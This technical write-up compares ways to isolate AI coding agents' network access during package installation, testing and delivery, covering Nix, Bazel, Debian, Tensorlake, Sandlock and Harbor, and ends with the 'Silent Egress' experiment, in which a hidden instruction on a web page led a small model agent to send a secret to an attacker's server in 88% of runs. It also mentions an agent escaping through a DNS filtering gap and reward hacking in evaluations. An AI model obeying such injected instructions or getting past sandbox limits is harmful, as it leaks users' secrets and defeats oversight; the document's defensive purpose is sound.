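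### Offline builds in Nix, Bazel and Debian

Nix, a package manager, describes each build in a recipe called a derivation. A fixed-output derivation, which must state the hash of its output in advance, has network access, but an ordinary derivation does not. Nix's *Advanced Attributes* gives the example of fetchurl, a function that takes a web address and a SHA-256 hash. After fetchurl downloads the file, Nix computes its hash, and the derivation fails if this differs from the stated hash. An ordinary derivation can then compile the downloaded source code offline.

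Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* calls this "carefully controlled impurity". The online program can affect later builds only through an output whose contents the recipe has fixed. However, the hash doesn't restrict what the program sends out during the download. A fixed-output derivation can run any program that ends with the right output. One participant in *Allow internet access during checkPhase?*, a Nix forum thread, suggested using this to run tests online and then write a predictable success message. Such a derivation would pass its hash check even if the tests had sent data elsewhere. To prevent leaks, an operator should allow only a plain download program such as fetchurl in the online step. Nix also normally clears environment variables before a build, which keeps out any tokens stored in them.

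Bazel, a build tool from Google, downloads outside code through repository rules, then compiles and tests in separate steps called actions. VirtusLab's *Reproducibility Concerns* explains that repository rules run first, outside the sandbox that Bazel uses for actions. An action then receives only the inputs that its rule declares. A repository rule can check a downloaded archive against a recorded SHA-256 hash, much as Nix does.

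Bazel does not fully separate download from execution. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) warns that repository rules can run arbitrary code, and that rules which call pip or npm may compile parts of a package, so package code can run during the online step. Build actions may also have network access, since a Bazel setting determines whether sandboxed actions get it by default. Android's configuration for building without external downloads has to combine three settings.

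A leftover cache can also make an incomplete offline build appear to work. VirtusLab's *Operating Bazel Builds in Air-Gapped Environments* recommends testing on a disposable machine with no reusable caches, and failing the test if anything tries to reach the public network, even if the build then finishes using an internal copy. An operator could use the same test to check an agent's sandbox before relying on its offline phase.

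The Linux distribution Debian requires its packagers to follow this separation. Debian's *Source packages* states that the required build steps "must not attempt network access", except to contact services that the build started on the same machine. The rule also covers tests that run during the build, but some packages in the non-free archive are exempt. Another rule forbids writing to the user's home directory, where a build could leave files for a later one.

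Debian's developers have argued about whether a harmless attempt to use the network during a build should count as a violation. In *Network access during build* (2016), Bernat objected to a serious bug report about a test that looked up a hostname and expected the lookup to fail. He noted that two of Debian's build tools already isolated the network. Another developer, in a message archived by the Linux news site LWN, recalled that the rule was meant to prevent leaks as well as changes in the build's result. In *Don't consider tests during build that can use internet if available*, Praveen (2025) proposed relaxing the rule to say only that builds "must not require" the network. He thought that enforcing isolation was a better way to keep builds offline than treating packages that attempt network access as defective, but Debian declined the change.

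Praveen's point about enforcement matters more for an agent's sandbox, because a written rule won't stop a malicious package. The stricter wording still has some value, because if every legitimate build stays offline, a blocked connection attempt is a reason to inspect the package.

### Splitting installation in the repair example

The operator can split the install phase of the repair example into a download and an offline build. The dataset download should also come before the build. In the original order, a malicious package could save the database password during the offline build and then send it out when the network opens for the dataset download. If both downloads come first, the network can stay closed from the start of the build until delivery.

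| Step | Reachable | Package code runs | What is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download packages | Registry | No | Lockfile and a registry token that permits only downloads |
| Download dataset | Data host | No | The dataset's address and expected hash |
| Build and install | Nothing | Yes | Repository, password file and downloaded files |
| Run tests | Nothing | Yes | The same, plus installed packages and test output |

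A separate container without the repository downloads the packages, and only the checked files move into the agent's sandbox. In the notation for leaks, N holds during the downloads, but U does not if the download program is trustworthy and someone has reviewed the lockfile. During the build, U and R hold but N does not. No step before delivery therefore meets all three conditions for a direct leak, whereas the original install phase did. A malicious package can still alter the repair or leave the password in a file for the deliver phase to send.

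For Python, the operator has to check that the download step runs no package code, because pip may run part of a source distribution's build code to find the package's dependencies, even when asked only to download it. The operator can avoid this by restricting pip to wheels or by using an ordinary download program to fetch each file in a complete lockfile.

### Scripts that download more files

Some install scripts exist to download other files, such as a browser for automated tests or a compiled program for the user's operating system, and these scripts fail in an offline build. Packages that compile native code can also fail, because node-gyp, the tool npm usually uses to compile them, normally downloads header files first. The lockfile records the package's hash but not the hashes of files its install script downloads.

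The best solution is to treat each extra file as another dependency. The operator records its address and hash, downloads it in the online step and puts it where the script expects it. This is tedious when a script chooses among many files or doesn't accept a local copy. It is easier to use a package that already contains the compiled program, if one exists.

If a script must have network access, the operator can run it in a temporary container that holds no repository, password or token. The script can contact an outside host but has no secrets to send. Its output is still untrusted and should enter the sandbox only for the offline phase. This takes more work than approving the script in npm 12, which would let it run with any secrets available to the installation.

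### Packages that the agent needs mid-task

An agent may find during the tests that it needs another package. Rather than reopen registry access in the same sandbox, the operator can add the package to the lockfile, start a fresh sandbox, and carry over the agent's patch after inspecting it. This is slow, but it keeps download before execution.

A faster option is a download service outside the sandbox. The agent submits a package name and version, and the service downloads the files without running them and places them in the sandbox, whose own network stays closed. The service should accept only names and versions that already exist in the registry, never a URL supplied by the agent, because untrusted code could put a secret in the URL and have the service send it out. Even the choice among valid packages can reveal a few bits of information to anyone who sees the requests.

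When an agent has just chosen a package, no one has reviewed a hash for it. The service can record the hash at the first download to ensure that later runs receive the same file, but the first file remains unverified. A hash also doesn't help if the agent requests the wrong package. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* cites research that identified 13 types of package-name confusion across 1,232 documented attacks. A minimum release age or a list of approved packages gives some protection, but both will sometimes block a package that the task needs.

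The agent's own judgement is a weak safeguard if installation immediately follows the download. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents with substituted npm and Rust packages. Only Claude Opus refused before the package's code ran, and it did so only when the registry was an external site. With a local registry, Opus installed the package and warned the user afterwards, while Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.5 gave no warning in either case. If the agent or a scanner examines the files between the download and the build, it could warn the user before any package code runs.

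## Tensorlake: replacing the network policy of a running sandbox

Codex cloud closes the network at a point that OpenAI chose. Operators who build agents on rented sandboxes have to close it themselves, usually from an orchestrator, a program outside the sandbox that sends it commands and decides when each phase ends. Tensorlake rents out such sandboxes and now lets orchestrators replace the egress policy of a running sandbox. *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes*, Tensorlake's engineering account from September 2026, explains the method.

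A Tensorlake sandbox originally kept the network policy it received at creation. To close the network after setup, the operator took a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the sandbox's state, and restored it under stricter rules. The restored sandbox was under the new policy from the start, but each change required a snapshot and a restore, so a run with five policies needed four of each.

Replacing the policy in place avoids that delay and lets programs keep running. Kumar's *Secure AI Agent Execution with Dynamic Network Policies in Tensorlake Sandboxes* describes a four-phase pattern for a banking agent that relies on programs continuing to run between phases. But files and background processes from one phase remain in the next, so condition S for a delayed leak holds at every policy change. A snapshot also carries files into the next phase.

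### Enforcement outside the sandbox

Tensorlake enforces the policy with a firewall on the host machine. It ruled out running an enforcement program inside the sandbox because it does not trust the code there. In the repair example, a malicious package could alter such a program during installation, before the orchestrator asked to close the network.

Each sandbox's traffic passes through a virtual network interface on the host and carries a source address that Tensorlake assigns. Every firewall rule refers to this address, so enforcement doesn't depend on anything the sandbox reports about itself. The address identifies the sandbox but not the programs in it, so a policy applies equally to the agent's commands and to a background process that a package left running.

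Union, a platform for AI workflows, has an allowlist that works only if the code it restricts cooperates. According to Union's *Networking*, the platform starts two proxies that refuse any destination outside the list, and sets environment variables that direct programs to those proxies. Ordinary tools such as pip and git use these variables, but a hostile program can ignore them and connect directly, so Union warns operators not to rely on the allowlist for untrusted code. It recommends its "blocked" mode instead, in which the kernel gives the process a network with no outside connection and the operator copies in any data beforehand.

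Union sets the network mode for each command, so one session can install packages under an allowlist and then run the tests with network access blocked. In a remote sandbox, a command can narrow the session's policy but not widen it.

### Why addresses are not enough

Operators write policies with hostnames, but a packet carries only the numerical address of its destination. One address may serve fifty hostnames, and a large site may change its addresses at any time. A simple firewall looks up each name once, when the operator applies the policy, and stores the result. It then blocks legitimate downloads if an allowed site changes its address. Traffic to a site on a blocklist gets through if that site changes its address, because no rule covers the new one. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) also considers address rules insufficient for agents on Kubernetes,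 a system for managing containers.

The owner of a domain name can also deliberately change its address after the firewall checks it but before the program connects. The program then connects to an address the firewall didn't check, which might belong to the cloud metadata service, an internal service from which cloud machines can obtain credentials. Tensorlake prevents this by having the same component check the address and make the connection.

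### How the proxy checks a connection

That component is a proxy on the host. When a policy contains a hostname, the firewall redirects all the sandbox's TCP connections, on every port, to the proxy. TCP is the protocol beneath most web, Git and package traffic. If a policy lists only addresses, the kernel enforces it without the proxy.

When the agent in the repair example downloads its dataset, the proxy accepts the connection and waits up to half a second for the first bytes. On an encrypted connection, these bytes belong to the TLS handshake, which normally includes the destination's hostname as unencrypted text in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. An unencrypted web request has the hostname in its Host header. The proxy reads the hostname without decrypting anything and checks it against the policy. Deny rules take priority over allow rules.

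The proxy then looks up the name itself, discards any forbidden addresses and connects to one that remains. It never falls back on the address that the program chose. If a program puts the data host's name in its handshake but directs the connection to another server, the proxy still connects it to the data host. Even when the hostname matches, the proxy refuses internal addresses, including those of the metadata service, private networks and other sandboxes, unless the policy explicitly lists the address.

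Some connections have no readable name, for instance because the client encrypted that part of the handshake or because the protocol requires the server to send first. The proxy then checks only the address, and under an allowlist it refuses any address the operator hasn't listed.

Tensorlake claims that looking up names in the proxy also addresses domain fronting, in which a client shows one hostname in the handshake and requests another inside the encrypted connection. This claim seems too broad, because both names may belong to sites on the same content delivery network, whose machines serve many customers. The proxy may then connect to the right machine but be unable to detect which site the program requests. E2B, another sandbox provider, warns in its *Internet access* documentation that allowing one hostname on shared infrastructure can also allow access to other destinations at the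 same endpoint.

Tensorlake chose not to decrypt traffic because doing so would break programs that accept only a particular certificate and would mean reading customers' data. As a result, it cannot limit HTTP methods as Codex does, or paths as Copilot does.

*Sandbox Network Isolation*, by the research organisation METR, describes a stricter proxy on Hawk, METR's platform for evaluating AI models. For hosts on its simple list, the proxy permits only read requests with almost no body, plus the requests Git needs to clone from three large code hosts. An agent can therefore clone a repository but not push to it. An agent can still send data out in read requests, as it can under Codex's method limit.

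### DNS answers that expire

For UDP traffic, which includes the newer web protocol QUIC, Tensorlake's proxy uses DNS lookups rather than reading hostnames from the traffic itself. When a program looks up an allowed name, the proxy intercepts the query, obtains the answer and checks that it matches the query. It adds the returned addresses to the firewall's permitted set before passing the answer to the program, so the firewall already allows them when the program connects.

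Each entry lasts as long as the DNS record's time to live (TTL), the period for which the answer is valid. With a TTL of 60 seconds, the program can send UDP packets to that address for 60 seconds. The firewall rechecks every packet, so an exchange can't continue after the entry expires. This control is looser than the one for TCP because the firewall permits an address that other people's services may share.

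Denied names are harder to enforce. The proxy refuses lookups for them and may privately look up their addresses to block those too. When Tensorlake applies a policy, it also tries to look up exact denied names and blocks the resulting addresses for 30 seconds, but a failed lookup doesn't prevent the sandbox from starting. If the policy only lists forbidden destinations, a program may still reach one of them through a hard-coded address. Under an allowlist, the firewall drops that traffic by default.

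A DNS query can itself carry data, because the name in it may reach a server that the name's owner controls. In OpenAI's research sandboxes, a gap in DNS filtering let an agent reach an outside service. Tensorlake's current documentation, *Networking*, states that turning internet access off and leaving the allowlist empty blocks everything, including DNS, so this is the right setting for untrusted code.

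### Connections that are already open

Linux can replace a complete set of firewall rules in one step, so no packet is checked against a mixture of old and new rules. But Linux's connection tracker records each connection that the firewall has admitted, and later packets on an open connection may pass because of that record, without a check against the new rules. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to update this kind of remembered result whenever authority changes.

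Tensorlake solves the problem with a generation number that increases when the policy changes. The firewall marks each new connection with the current number and drops packets from connections marked with an older number. The following timeline shows the difference in the repair example, assuming package scripts run during installation.

| Time | Event | Firewall that relies on earlier decisions | Tensorlake's firewall |
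|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An install script opens a connection to an allowed host and leaves a process holding it | Admits the connection and records it | Admits the connection and marks it as generation 1 |
| 10:04 | The orchestrator applies a policy that allows no outbound access | Refuses new connections but keeps the record | Refuses new connections and moves to generation 2 |
| 10:05 | The tests start, with the database password still readable | The old connection remains usable | The old connection is already cut off |
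| 10:06 | The leftover process sends data over the old connection | Lets the packets through | Drops the packets |

With the simpler firewall, N(execute) is true even though the policy allows nothing.

Tensorlake's proxy adds a complication. For each connection it admits, it creates a relay, joining one connection from the sandbox to another from the host to the destination. The host's half could stay open even after the firewall dropped the sandbox's packets, so an update has to cancel the relay as well. The full procedure has five steps:

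1. **Validate.** Tensorlake checks the new policy and prepares the complete set of firewall rules before changing anything live. It rejects malformed entries.
2. **Record as pending.** It saves the new policy so that it can recover if something interrupts the update.
3. **Cancel old relays.** The proxy ends relays from earlier generations and prevents any lookup still in progress from creating another under the old policy.
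4. **Apply the rules.** The firewall installs the new rules and generation number in one step, then drops packets from older connections. It also drops packets that claim to continue a connection it has never recorded.
5. **Commit.** Tensorlake marks the pending policy as current, and the proxy uses it for new connections.

If a failure occurs after validation and Tensorlake cannot confirm that the new policy is in force, it ends the sandbox. Returning to the previous policy would preserve the work but might allow connections that the operator wanted to close. In the timeline, returning to generation 1 at 10:04 could let the leftover process reconnect just before the tests start.

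If the sandbox ends at the start of the tests, the operator loses only downloads and can repeat them. A failure just before delivery could destroy the finished repair, so the orchestrator should copy the patch out before it requests the policy change for delivery.

### Conflicting accounts of the same product

Yadav's *Your Sandbox Shouldn't Keep Its Install-Time Network Access*, a community article that Tensorlake recommends, says that established connections survive when the policy is tightened. *Network Policy*, from the documentation for Harbor, an evaluation framework that can use Tensorlake's sandboxes, also said on 22 September 2026 that policy changes did not interrupt established connections. Tensorlake's engineering account from September 2026 says the opposite.

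Harbor and Yadav are probably describing an earlier release. Harbor's documentation also describes Tensorlake looking up hostnames once, when it applies a policy, but Tensorlake now checks them for each connection and calls that change recent. Tensorlake lists Yadav's article without a date, and none of these accounts dates the change in how Tensorlake treats open connections. The September account is the one to rely on for a current sandbox because it agrees with the current documentation that when an update narrows the policy, every connection opened before the update loses access.

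The documentation describes updates that only widen access more exactly than the September account does. These updates don't affect open connections, because the new policy permits everything the old one did. If Tensorlake can't prove that an update only widens access, it treats the update as narrowing access.

### Five policies for the repair task

Yadav divides a run into install, fetch, execute, deliver and sealed phases, each with a complete network policy. In the repair example, the operator could use Tensorlake's two main settings, allow_out and allow_internet_access. The allow_out setting lists permitted destinations. Despite its name, allow_internet_access controls only DNS once allow_out has entries.

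| Phase | Work in this phase | allow_internet_access | allow_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | Download packages without running their code | True | The registry's hosts |
| Fetch | Download the dataset | True | The data host |
| Execute | Build the packages, edit the code, run the tests | False | Empty |
| Deliver | Push the branch | True | The code host |
| Sealed | Keep the sandbox for inspection | False | Empty |

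As in the split installation, the build runs after both downloads. PyPI needs more than one entry because it serves its index and package files from different hosts. Moving from install to fetch allows access to the data host but removes access to PyPI, so Tensorlake treats it as a narrowing update and closes any connection still open from the package download.

After Tensorlake accepts the execute policy, the orchestrator should wait for the sandbox to apply it before starting the tests. Tensorlake displays the new policy immediately, but the sandbox applies it shortly afterwards, and the API does not report when it has finished. Until then the old policy is still in force, so tests that start too early could reach the data host. The orchestrator can keep trying to transfer data from that host until an attempt fails. This check is reasonably reliable because no package code has yet had a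 chance to tamper with the download tool.

Delivery is the weakest phase because it allows a delayed leak, and any process still running from the tests can also reach the code host. If the operator instead pushes the inspected patch from a fresh sandbox, the original sandbox can go straight from execute to sealed.

Sealing stops outgoing connections but not incoming ones. Tensorlake can make a port in the sandbox reachable from the internet, and a program listening there could return data to whoever connects. No such port is open by default, but an operator who opened one, for example to show a preview, has to close it separately.

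In Kumar's pattern, the model may propose an action, but only the orchestrator can authorise a phase. The Tensorlake API key must therefore stay out of the sandbox, because it is a bearer credential and any code that holds it can reopen the network with a single request.

### Failed, empty and mistaken updates

Tensorlake's proxy mostly fails closed, meaning that a fault blocks access rather than permitting it. If the proxy stops, connections that need it fail. If it cannot read a sandbox's policy or resolve a hostname, it refuses the connection.

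If the execute policy contains a malformed entry, Tensorlake rejects the request and leaves the fetch policy in place, so an orchestrator that ignores the error will run the tests with the data host still reachable. A misspelt but well-formed hostname is safer because Tensorlake accepts the policy and the sandbox can't reach the intended host, unless someone else owns the misspelt name, in which case the sandbox could connect to their server.

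An empty list means different things in different products. In Harbor, an allowlist with no hosts blocks all egress. In Tensorlake, an empty allow_out permits everything unless the operator also turns off internet access. In E2B, an update replaces all existing egress rules and, according to E2B's API reference, omitting a field clears it, so an empty update removes every restriction. If an orchestrator finds no required hosts for the execute phase and sends only an empty list, it would close the network in Harbor but open it in Tensorlake or E2B.

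Even a correctly written hostname rule in E2B lets the sandbox reach more than the named host, because it also permits all traffic to a DNS server, by default Google's public server at 8.8.8.8. An operator can choose other servers or allow none. E2B checks hostnames only on ports 80 and 443, the usual web ports, and uses address rules on all others. If an address is on both the allow list and the deny list, E2B allows it, whereas Tensorlake would block it. An operator who moves a policy from one provider to the other therefore has to rewrite it.

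E2B's description of updates does not explain what happens to open connections. Until a test shows otherwise, an operator should assume that they survive.

### Harbor's policies for setup, agent and verifier

Harbor runs an agent on a task in a sandbox and then runs a verifier, which scores the result. Task authors restrict the network for security and to prevent reward hacking, which here could mean finding the answer online instead of doing the task. A Harbor task file sets a baseline policy and can override it for the agent and the verifier. The agent is installed under the baseline policy and its override applies only while it works, so an author can have the sandbox download Claude Code and then allow only Anthropic's API.

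Harbor's example sets a public baseline, lets the agent reach only PyPI and OpenAI's API, and gives the verifier no network access. Tensorlake's *Strengthening agent evaluation environments* shows how Harbor applies these policies in one sandbox. When the agent finishes, Harbor restores the public baseline, then cuts off the network for the verifier. In between, a process the agent left running could use the open internet. Harbor restores the baseline again after scoring.

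Prime Intellect, which applies Harbor's policies on its own platform, avoids this gap by keeping the agent's restrictions in place through scoring. On Tensorlake, a task author could preinstall the software in the sandbox's image and set the baseline to no network.

If a provider doesn't support the requested mode, Harbor rejects the task rather than run it with a weaker policy. Harbor lists 17 environments that can run without a network, but only 10 that can change policy after starting.

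### Testing lockdown

Most of this evidence comes from vendors describing their own products. In two tests the company describes in Tensorlake's documentation, a sandbox without internet access failed to look up a hostname, and a deny rule blocked one site while another remained reachable. Neither test involved changing a policy during a run or keeping a connection open across lockdown. There appears to be no published independent test of live policy updates in Tensorlake or E2B. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates for the framework, and METR tells Hawk's users to verify isolation themselves when they use an outside provider.

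An operator can test lockdown with their own server. During installation, a test program opens a connection to the server and keeps it open. After the orchestrator applies the execute policy, the program tries to send data over the old connection and over a new one. The operator then has to check whether the server received any data. A successful connection inside the sandbox is weak evidence that data can get out, because both Tensorlake and E2B may accept a TCP connection before they decide whether to block it. The test should also include UDP and DNS, because both are part of the boundary, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out for DNS.

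## Sandlock: different permissions for each step on a developer's machine

Tensorlake changes the permissions of one rented sandbox as a run proceeds. Sandlock, an open-source tool for Linux, can also tighten permissions during a run, but it mainly works by giving each command its own sandbox on the developer's machine, without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng described it in May 2026. Wang (2026), who runs the company behind Sandlock, says in the programme of Open Source Summit Europe that it aims to make the overhead of confinement low enough to confine every command an agent runs.

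Startup time matters because an agent may run installers, test runners and download tools dozens of times a minute, and a container can take a few hundred milliseconds to start. The machine also holds SSH keys and other projects that most commands don't need to read. Sandlock therefore blocks access to any file or network destination the developer hasn't listed.

### What the kernel decides and what a supervisor decides

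A program opens files and connections by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandlock combines three Linux features that restrict these requests.

Landlock lets an ordinary program give up access to files and network ports. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2024) explains that administrators used to write such policies separately from any actual run, which made them broader than necessary. With Landlock, an unprivileged process can set a policy that suits the program about to run. The restrictions also apply to any processes that the program starts later, according to the kernel documentation, *Landlock*. Landlock's network rules specify ports rather than hosts, so they can allow encrypted web traffic but can't limit it to PyPI.

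A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs when a process makes a system call. Sandlock uses one to refuse risky calls that Landlock does not cover. The filter can read a call's number and raw arguments, but it can't read data in memory that an argument points to, such as a destination address.

Seccomp user notification fills this gap. The kernel pauses the call and notifies another process, the supervisor, which can read the program's memory. The supervisor can refuse the call, carry it out itself or tell the kernel to continue. If the supervisor stops running, later calls of this kind fail.

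Wang and Zheng assign the kernel the decisions Sandlock can make before the program starts, and the supervisor those that depend on run-time values. If neither can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

| Question in the repair task | When the answer is known | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| May the tests read the developer's SSH keys? | Before the program starts | Landlock |
| May a package make a forbidden system call? | Before the program starts | Seccomp filter |
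| Does this connection go to the registry? | When the program tries to connect | Supervisor |
| Is the test runner about to start? | When a process asks to start it | Supervisor |

The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns developers not to base security policy on user notification. If the supervisor approves a call and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the arguments again, and another thread may have changed them since the check. Sandlock avoids this for connections by copying the destination, checking the copy and making the connection itself. It uses Landlock to enforce file-path rules wherever it can. Before it approves a new program, it freezes every process that could alter the program's arguments. If it can't, the program does not start. These measures address the risk in principle, but they make Sandlock's safety depend on the supervisor's code as well as the kernel's.

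### Network rules for one command

An empty list of destinations blocks all outbound traffic in Sandlock, as in Harbor but not in Tensorlake. When a rule names a host, Sandlock looks up the address once, at the start of the command, and keeps it until the command ends, so the owner of the name can't redirect the program later. The address can become outdated in longer runs, but this matters less for a command that lasts a few seconds.

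Sandlock writes the addresses into a private hosts file, so the program does not need a DNS server to find an allowed host. The program can't create a UDP socket unless the developer adds a UDP rule, which blocks ordinary DNS queries by default. The supervisor had to handle permitted UDP traffic because Landlock did not cover it when the paper appeared. Linux 7.2 has since added UDP rules to Landlock, as Cervesato (2026), in *[PATCH v2] landlock08* records, so the kernel could take over part of this work.

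A developer's machine also runs background services that other programs contact through local sockets. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, an offline command should reach such a service only if the service is trusted or also confined. The project's README, published as docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*, describes a Landlock restriction on abstract sockets, which have no file path. It does not mention the many services whose sockets have file paths, so a developer should test whether an offline command can reach them.

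### Closing the network when a new program starts

Sandlock's callback is a function that the developer of an agent writes and that runs outside the sandbox. It can turn the start of a new program into lockdown:

1. The package installer runs with access to the registry.
2. A process in the sandbox asks the kernel to start the test runner, and the kernel pauses the request.
3. The supervisor passes the command and its arguments to the callback.
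4. The callback removes every permitted destination, and the supervisor then lets the test runner start.

In the published source, *sandlock-core 0.8.3* on docs.rs, Sandlock keeps the new program paused until the callback returns. With Tensorlake, tests could start under the old policy for a short time after an update, but Sandlock's pause prevents this for new connections.

The callback can't restore network access that it has revoked. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) likewise describes the restriction as permanent, and allows grants before then only within limits set at the start. Delivery therefore has to happen in another sandbox. Narrowing network access in stages requires care because, in version 0.8.3, the function that restricts access replaces the list of addresses without itself checking that the new list is shorter.

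The callback's main weakness is recognising programs. If it checks for the name "pytest", it misses the same test runner under another name. Hostile code can rename a tool or do the tool's work itself. Importing code into a running Python process does not start a new program, so it does not trigger the callback. Wang and Zheng therefore use the name as a signal to tighten the rules, and rely on the file and network rules to confine the code. If the callback misses the test runner, the registry stays reachable during the tests and the developer sees no error.

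It is safer to close the network when the first new program starts, whatever its name, as the README's example does. But an installer often starts other programs, such as Git, that may still need the network. The rule is easier to apply when the download and the build are separate steps, because a program that only downloads has little reason to start another.

Neither the paper nor the README explains what happens to connections that are already open when the callback revokes access. The supervisor checks new connections and some requests to send data, but the documents do not establish that it checks every write to an old connection. Checking only at the start is a common way to save work in the kernel. For one of Landlock's new UDP rights, Buffet (2026), in *[PATCH v5 1/6] landlock* explains that the kernel checks when a program configures a socket, not at each send or receive, to avoid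 slowing traffic down. Until a test shows otherwise, a developer should assume that old connections survive the callback.

The agent's own software can usually identify the test step before running it, without inferring it from a program's name, so it can start the tests in a new sandbox that never had network access.

### The repair task as separate processes

Sandlock can connect separately confined processes with a pipe, which passes one process's output to the next. In the paper's example, one process reads a private file and passes the contents to a second process that can't open the file. Each process also has its own network rules, so a developer can give one process access to private data and another access to the network.

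The repair task could use three processes, with a review of the patch before the last one starts:

| Process | What it can read | What it can reach | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Lockfile and registry token | Registry and data host | Packages and dataset, sent through a pipe |
| Build and test | Repository, password file and downloaded files | Nothing | Patch and test output |
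| Push | Fresh clone and reviewed patch | Code host | The new branch |

The download process fetches the files, checks their hashes and writes them to the pipe as one archive. It runs no package code. Even if someone tampered with the download program, it couldn't send the database password, because it can't read the repository.

The build-and-test process unpacks the archive, installs the packages and runs the tests. The agent's editing commands can run under the same rules. Package code can read the password, but it has no network access at any time, so nobody has to cut off access at the right moment. The developer should also use Sandlock's option for a clean environment, because package code could otherwise read the registry token from an environment variable.

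Data flows from the networked process to the private one, which is the safe direction. A pipe directly from the tests to the push would reverse that flow and allow a delayed leak through the patch. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what each process can do but does not control what passes through the pipe. A person or a program therefore has to inspect the patch before the push. The fresh clone also contains the password file, but the code host already has that file, and no package code has run in the clone.

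Even without a pipe, processes that share a directory can pass data through it, which undoes the separation between them. Compilers and test tools often need to write temporary files, and Wang and Zheng suggest giving each tool access to the directories it uses, such as /tmp. If the test and push processes share /tmp, a package can leave the password there for a process with network access to read. Each process should have its own temporary directory. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until someone decides whether to keep them.

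Information can still pass between the three processes through the agent's conversation, as it could between phases, because the agent's software runs outside them and reads their output. Wang and Zheng had a stricter arrangement in mind, the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and another has tools but never reads that text. If an agent has a single conversation, separate processes protect it well against malicious packages, but less well against a prompt injection that reaches the model.

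### Separate processes and changing policies

As with Tensorlake, changing the network policy of a running sandbox leaves its files and memory in place. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has a similar limit by design. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* states that an operator can replace the network rules while a sandbox runs, but the file and process rules are fixed at creation. In the notation for leaks, replacing the network rules changes N between phases but leaves R and S unchanged.

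Sandlock's callback can also deny access to a path. It could block the password file when the tests start, but it can't erase a copy that a package made during installation.

Separate processes change all three conditions. Each command starts with its own memory and can open only the files on its own list. Before a command begins, Sandlock closes inherited files and connections, except standard input, output and error, so a connection left over from the download doesn't pass to the tests. Condition S still holds wherever the developer provides a pipe or a shared directory, but the developer can list and inspect those places.

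Processes with different rights can also run at the same time. If the agent needs another package during the tests, it can start a second download process while the test process stays offline. This avoids restoring network access to an environment where code has already run. The package name still needs the same checks as with any download service.

With this approach, the developer has to divide the task into steps. Wang and Zheng concede that a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted content and outside communication together. For example, a test that calls a live service with a real API key needs all three at once, so a pipe can't separate them. Sandlock enforces whatever division the developer chooses, even if it is a poor one. Software support is also uneven. In August 2026, Multikernel's Go library offered the callback but not yet pipelines.

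### Ten checks and a few benchmarks

The evidence comes from Wang and Zheng's own preliminary tests on one computer with a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. They ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed or denied something as specified, and it passed all ten. Four covered reading and writing files, two covered connections, and two confirmed that one process in a pipeline could read a private directory while an adjacent process could not. The other two tested limits on memory and the number of processes.

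None of the ten revoked network access during a run, and the pipeline checks compared file access, not network access. The published source includes a test that a program can't regain network rights after a restriction, but it checks Sandlock's internal record rather than real traffic. Wang and Zheng also did not test Sandlock against an attacker. This is the larger gap because the race described in the Linux manual would arise only if hostile code tried to cause it.

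The performance results are stronger. The startup figures below come from the README on docs.rs, and the others come from the paper. Redis is an in-memory database that developers often use as a benchmark.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | 2 ms | 7 ms | 307 ms |
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
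| Median round trip for a small message | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds | 19 microseconds |

At these rates, Sandlock would add a total of a quarter of a second to 50 commands, while starting a new Docker container for each command would add about 15 seconds. A developer can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container running, but then every command shares that container's permissions.

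The difference in Redis throughput is within measurement noise, although the README reports a slightly larger loss, with Sandlock running at 97.1% of normal speed. The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it is little guide to the speed of connections that the supervisor has to check. The round-trip test measured the added delay for those connections at about 35 microseconds. This is negligible compared with a request to a language model, which takes at least 100 milliseconds. A test suite that made 10,000 small requests to a local service, one after another, would take about a third of a second longer.

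Python, make, Node and pytest all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng leave a wider study of compatibility to future work. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later for all its protections.

Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws and side channels (leaks through effects such as timing). Every command shares the developer's kernel, so a package that exploited a kernel flaw could reach the SSH keys and everything else on the machine. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when several customers run hostile code on the same hardware. A developer who expects hostile packages could run Sandlock inside a virtual machine, which would keep the separate permissions for each command and add a second kernel between the packages and the SSH keys.

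## The Silent Egress experiment: prompt defences compared with network limits

*Silent Egress* (2026) measured attacks, unlike the published tests of Sandlock and Tensorlake, which involved no attacker. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay gave an agent a secret, showed it a malicious web page and recorded how often it contacted the attacker's server. They then repeated the attack with several defences, some that instruct the model and others that restrict its requests.

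### A summary task with a hidden instruction

The agent was a Python program built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight language model that ran locally. It had a tool for making web requests. The secret was in the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The program fetched that page automatically and added its title, description and text to the context. The page contained instructions to send the secret to an outside address. Lan and colleagues call this implicit prompt injection, because the instructions can arrive in a preview the user never sees.

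The instructions appeared in the page's title, description, body or link text. The page loaded either directly or through redirects, and the instructions were to send the secret either in one request or in four fragments. These choices gave 16 configurations, with 30 runs each. The experimenters' server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received, so the results did not depend on what the agent reported. Another 120 runs used harmless pages as a control.

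The attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 attacked runs (88%) and in none of the control runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer looked harmless, so a filter that checks only answers would have missed nearly all of them. Redirects made almost no difference. Splitting the secret across four requests reduced the number of runs in which the attack reached the server from 238 of 240 to 185 of 240, because the small model had to follow longer instructions.

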